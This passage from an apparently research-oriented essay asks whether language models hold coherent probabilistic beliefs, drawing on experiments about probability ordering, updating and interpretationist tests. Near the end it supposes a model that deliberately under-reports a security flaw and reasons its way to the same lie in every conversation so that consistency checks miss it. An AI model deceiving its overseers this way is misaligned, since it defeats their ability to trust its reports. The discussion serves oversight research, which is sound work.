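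Models may break the rule because they never notice the implication, as happened to Anna's aunt with the calendar. Potash's results are consistent with this. On questions about which of three faults a machine had, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct and calculated answers differed by only 0.08 in log-odds when the prompt gave only verbal descriptions, such as "usually". The gap grew to 0.64 when the model had to work out how several connected statements combined, so vague wording was not the main difficulty.

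A researcher can test this with a prompt that states only the implication, as in the clean experiment above. If the model then gives the two credences in the right order, it had probably missed the connection. If it was judging by plausibility, it may agree that France borders Brazil and still give a low credence to "a country that borders Brazil".

### Which explanations predict a fall?

Some of these explanations predict only that separate answers will be in the wrong order. Others also predict that confidence in a claim will fall after the model learns that one of its consequences is true.

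| Explanation | Separate answers | After a consequence is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Sometimes reversed, mostly when the two credences are close | Sometimes a fall, mostly when the consequence was already nearly certain |
| Judging by plausibility | Reversed when the claim sounds more natural than its consequence | A fall if the consequence brings the wrong picture to mind |
| Shortcuts from training text | Reversed when the consequence is less familiar | Little change, because the model relies on memory |
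| No shared record | Contradictions remain uncorrected | No fall |
| Missed implication | Reversed when the implication takes work to see | A fall if the model thinks the consequence counts against the claim |
| Implicature | No effect | A fall if the model thinks a speaker would have said more |

A researcher can choose claims for which random errors would rarely make confidence appear to fall. Suppose a model's true credences are 0.50 that Anna is in Paris and 0.55 that she is in France. When it reports the two separately, random errors put Paris above France 36% of the time. But learning that Anna is in France should raise the credence in Paris to 0.50 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91, and errors of the same size would make that rise look like a fall only about 0.2% of the time.

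The opposite happens when the consequence was almost certain from the start. If the model gives 0.30 for Paris and 0.95 for Europe, random errors would almost never make the separate answers rank Paris above Europe. But learning that Anna is in Europe should raise Paris only to 0.32, so random errors would make confidence appear to fall in about 46% of single pairs of readings. Falls in the Europe test would therefore mean little unless they remained after averaging. Frequent falls in the France test would need an explanation other than random error.

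## What do violations show about whether models have beliefs?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Anna is in Paris", and then 0.20 after the prompt adds that she is in France. The updating rule predicts a rise only if four assumptions are all true: the model has coherent credences, the measured probabilities match them, the model recognizes that being in Paris implies being in France, and it treats the added sentence as a plain fact. The drop shows that at least one of these assumptions is false but not which one, as Duhem argued about failed predictions in physics. It therefore doesn't establish that the model has no real beliefs about where Anna is.

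### Which assumption takes the blame

A researcher can put rough numbers on this. Say her credence is 0.80 that the model has coherent credences, 0.60 that the measurement is faithful, 0.95 that the model sees the implication and 0.90 that it takes the sentence as fact. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.41. Suppose a violation can't happen in that case and is equally likely in every other. Then a violation changes her credence in an assumption from p to

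(p − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41)

Her credence that the model has coherent credences falls from 0.80 to 0.66. Her credence in the measurement falls further, from 0.60 to 0.32, because she trusted it least to begin with. If careful checks had first raised her credence in each of the three assumptions other than coherence to 0.99, the same violation would have lowered her credence that the model is coherent from 0.80 to 0.11.

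| Assumption | How to check it | What would put the blame here |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is faithful | Repeat it, and measure confidence in other ways | The fall disappears after averaging, or appears with only one method |
| The model sees the implication | State the implication in both prompts | The fall disappears |
| The model takes the sentence as fact | Ask how likely it now is that Anna is in France, and make the source a phone that only reports the country | The answer is well below 1, or the fall disappears with the phone |
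| The model has coherent credences | No direct check | The fall survives all the other checks |

Faulty measurements can look like incoherent beliefs. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured confidence from the first token of models' answers in Russian and English. In one version, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option clashed with the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results. A filter meant to catch prompts where the permitted answers got little probability missed this fault and two others. Dragonevskiy noticed the three faults only because the models seemed to contradict themselves from one question format to another.

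A model's agreement with a rule also doesn't prove that it applies the rule. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but sounds absurd as an assertion. The models mostly recognised this, and they accepted such sentences much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet. But their judgements were inconsistent. If a speaker had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, the models allowed the speaker to say only that it was not raining, yet when asked separately who might say the odd sentence, they included that same speaker. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a known paradox instead of thinking about the speaker. A model could likewise agree that everyone in Paris is in France but not use this when it gives probabilities.

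### Irrational, or not a believer at all

If a violation survives every check, the model may be irrational, or the standards of rationality may not apply to it at all. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case "arational". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but that word wouldn't apply to a toaster. Contradictory numbers alone can't show which explanation is right for a model, since a random number generator would produce them too.

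Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, even if it represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not a defect. Training on text rewards whatever helps to predict the text, so a false picture of the world is not a defect in such a model if it is simpler and predicts better. Most chatbots are trained further on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a goal and become beliefs. On this view, the same contradiction could be irrational in a chatbot but not in the text predictor it came from.

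However, the purpose of a training process may not determine what the resulting system does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, not truth, yet people often form true beliefs because such beliefs are useful. If only the selection process mattered, human beliefs wouldn't aim at truth either. Raters' approval is also an uncertain sign of truth, because they reward answers that seem true to them.

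### Does belief predict behaviour?

Interpretationist philosophers avoid the question of what a model's states are for. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming it is rational. Smolin and Wilder turned part of this idea into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case, they asked 16 questions about one unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Three were about how likely this was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote against the player.

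Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

ln [P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β × ln [z / (1 − z)]

The values of α and β depend on the question, but β is always positive, so a model that is more convinced that a player is the werewolf must be more likely to vote against that player. The value of z was estimated from some of the answers and used to predict the others. These predictions would fail if a model had no stable view of the case.

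For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also worked for subject areas and types of decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the probability given in reply to one plain request had over 90% of the predictive power of z, which suggests that their stated confidence is much more informative than that of the small models Ghosh and colleagues tested.

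Weaker models were less consistent. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice in three ways: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three call for action above the same probability, but weaker models often needed more confidence to take the bet. The best models hardly showed this effect.

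A sceptic can answer that a spreadsheet would pass the same test. Suppose it turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score and based every answer on that score. One number would then predict all its answers, but few people would say the spreadsheet believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

Their test also doesn't cover implication, because all 16 questions about a case concern the same fact. A model with a stable confidence of 0.50 in the Paris claim and 0.40 in the France claim could pass the test on both claims and still break the ordering rule. So their results are compatible with the violations other researchers have found.

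### Can a next-word predictor be coherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that contradictions follow from the way language models produce answers.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | Lyon | Paris | Lyon or Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Most probable answer** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
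| **Weighted average** | | **21%** | **25%** | **46%** |

Each hypothesis is coherent. But a model that outputs the most probable answer to each question will give 40% for Paris and 30% for "Lyon or Paris", which breaks the ordering rule. Betting at its probabilities could mean buying a ticket that pays $100 if Anna is in Lyon for $30, buying one that pays $100 if she is in Paris for $40, and selling one that pays $100 if she is in either city for $30. These bets together lose $40 wherever she is. Choosing answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, makes the contradictions worse. A person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages, which are coherent.

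Goldstein thinks this casts doubt on whether language models have beliefs and desires. On this argument, even coherent numbers inside the network would not be beliefs, because they only affect which words are likely to come next and don't combine with desires to produce actions.

But the example works only because no answer about Lyon or Paris has a probability above one half. A model could work out the average first, in its layers or in written reasoning, and then put nearly all its probability on "25%" as the next words. Goldstein accepts that this is possible but expects training to discourage it, because what people write about likelihoods varies widely.

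The contradictions can also be very small in practice. In Goldstein's example, the model loses $40 on a combined stake of $300, or about 13 cents per dollar. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question in a separate session, the guaranteed loss averaged 0.2 cents per dollar. Its forecasts were still slightly incoherent, so Goldstein may be right that no such model is *ideally* rational, but a loss that small is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

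### Belief and understanding by degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
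- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

For example, researchers could test whether a model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" by shifting that representation towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using the representation.

Under this proposal, breaking the ordering rule counts against a model on one of the four standards. Breaking the updating rule less clearly counts against it, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's credences at different times must be consistent with each other. Philosophers disagree more about such requirements than about rules for credences held at one time. But if a model also rates Paris in advance as *less* likely given that Anna is in France, its credences are already inconsistent at a single time.

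Some of these standards reflect what is useful to researchers. A model might track truth in one way for cities and another for numbers, and so fail the uniformity standard. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and agree that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. A model trained on falsehoods would fail the accuracy standard, although a deceived person still has beliefs. So a low score may show only that describing that model in terms of beliefs isn't very useful.

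Betz and Richardson go further and treat some models as epistemic agents, which hold beliefs and revise them in response to evidence. They claim only that *suitably trained* language models can be rational, so one good example would prove the claim, and contradictions from other models, however many, could not refute it. They exclude systems that use a separate program to enforce consistency, as belief graphs do, because the rationality then comes from outside the model.

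Betz and Richardson's small models contradicted themselves until they trained on texts they had generated. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* reports that such models took more definite positions as their contradictions decreased, so they did not become consistent by growing vaguer. However, these models could only produce statements about which of 200 objects came before another, and Betz and Richardson measured credence as the probability of the missing word between two objects' names. This shows that predicting words can produce roughly coherent numbers, but doing so is much less than having beliefs about Paris.

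Dragonevskiy applies a similar idea to understanding. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines bets on at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε per dollar staked. For example, Anna's brother once gave 0.5 to Paris and 0.4 to France. A trader can use those two statements to guarantee 5 cents per dollar, so he fails the definition whenever k is at least 2 and ε is below 0.05. The definition limits the number of statements because checking a large set for contradictions can take impossibly long, for people as well as machines.

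By this measure, Qwen2.5 7B did almost perfectly on capital cities. Its typical violations were 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". That seems too strong, since a person can understand "higher than" without knowing which of two mountains is higher. But such a person would give a probability of about 50% each time, while the model confidently contradicted itself.

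The definition can also be too broad. No trader can exploit a model that answers 0.5 to everything, or one that consistently believes the Earth is flat. Dragonevskiy therefore treats coherence as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

### People break the rules too

Many people rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, but nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs. Goldstein thinks the comparison with language models fails. On this view, people mostly pursue what they want in light of what they believe, and their lapses are random slips or the effects of particular biases. A language model's contradictions are already explained by the probabilities of words, so beliefs aren't needed to explain them. But a complete account of someone's neurons would also explain what they do, without showing that they had no beliefs. Talk of beliefs can be useful at a different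 level of explanation, and Smolin and Wilder's predictions are evidence that it is useful for the best models.

A better reason to treat the cases differently is that we usually have more evidence about people. If Anna's brother said she was more likely to be in Paris than in France, we could still watch him book a flight to Paris and pack a French phrasebook to visit her, so his odd numbers would hardly matter. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers have less evidence about a model, which can't collect winnings from a bet and may not care about money. When a model's stated numbers are most of the evidence for its beliefs, a contradiction between them weakens the case for those beliefs more. But researchers can also reset a model, ask it the same question a thousand times and alter its activations, which they can't do with a person.

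People also tend to remember their corrections. If someone showed the brother that his two numbers were inconsistent, he would change one and probably avoid the mistake next week. A model can also correct itself within a conversation, but it usually starts the next one without the correction.

### One set of credences or many?

Goldstein's argument is about separate conversations. A model that can see its earlier answers of 30% for Lyon and 40% for Paris can work out that "Lyon or Paris" should get 70%. Goldstein therefore allows that each conversation might create an agent with beliefs, even if the underlying model is not one. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, similarly describe a model as a mixture of views, and different prompts as a way to sample them. If they are right, comparing a model's answer about Paris in one conversation with its answer about France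 in another is a bit like comparing answers from Anna's sister and brother. Each sibling may be coherent even if the sister's number for Paris is higher than the brother's number for France.

Dragonevskiy shows how training on text could produce this. Suppose half the writers in the training data say that Anna is in Paris and half deny it. Those who say so write 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give Paris a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Both are correct predictions about text, but a user's writing style is no evidence of where Anna is. A trader could sell the model a ticket that pays a dollar if Anna is in Paris for 70 cents, buy it back for 30 cents, and be sure of making 40 cents. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

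Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's view varies between conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. But the answers that followed one piece also helped to predict the answers that followed another. Part of a model's view therefore seems to be shared across conversations, while the rest develops separately in each one.

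Their method could also show where ordering violations come from. A researcher could have a model reason about Anna's travels, copy the conversation, and ask about Paris in one copy and France in the other. Both answers would follow the same reasoning, but the model wouldn't see one when giving the other. If the model rated France at least as likely as Paris within each pair, and violations appeared only between answers that followed different reasoning, the contradictions would come from different sets of credences. If violations were also common within pairs, different sets of credences would not explain them. A researcher could test updating the same way by adding "Anna is in France" to one copy.

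Without a test like this, someone can always use the idea of many views to excuse a contradiction by assigning the clashing answers to different believers. Coherence within a conversation isn't conclusive either, since a model may just be sticking to its earlier answers. Goldstein compares this to a person honouring past choices that no longer match their preferences.

### Checking answers that nobody knows

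Consistency can be useful for overseeing models even if they have no beliefs. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that researchers can check consistency when the truth is hard to establish.

Wu and colleagues tested whether stable answers are more often right. They added a harmless sentence to each question, such as a remark about when artists release records before a question about a singer's 2019 record. They compared 30 answers with the addition to 30 without it. On short factual questions, this measure of stability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time, on average over 16 models. The figure was 79% for repeating the unchanged question and 49%, no better than chance, for the models' stated confidence. On a set of statistics questions, the figure for stability was only 60%. A wrong answer can also be stable because the model has learned the mistake thoroughly.

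A coherent model can still be wrong, as when it consistently believes the Earth is flat, and it can also be deceptive. Suppose a model is nearly certain that a program has a security flaw but reports a probability of 2%. If it also reports 3% for "the program has a flaw of some kind", its answers are coherent because the broader claim gets the higher probability. Asking the questions in separate conversations may expose a carelessly told lie, because the model can't look up its earlier answers. But if it reasons its way to the same lie each time, its answers will still agree. To detect that, a researcher needs independent evidence about the program or about what the model represents internally.

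Goldstein suggests using incoherence more directly, to take resources from a dangerous AI by offering it trades on which it is certain to lose. This would work only if the AI could not consult a record of its earlier trades.

Developers could also train models to be coherent, but this can remove contradictions without making the answers better. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions while penalising it for any guaranteed profit a trader could make from its answers. Two of the four runs failed. Dragonevskiy found that a model could fail by giving 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts kept eight of ten later runs stable. Those runs almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but their accuracy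 on new facts was about the same as without the trader (85% and 83%). This remedy also requires facts that people can already check, and consistency tests are most useful where there are few such facts.
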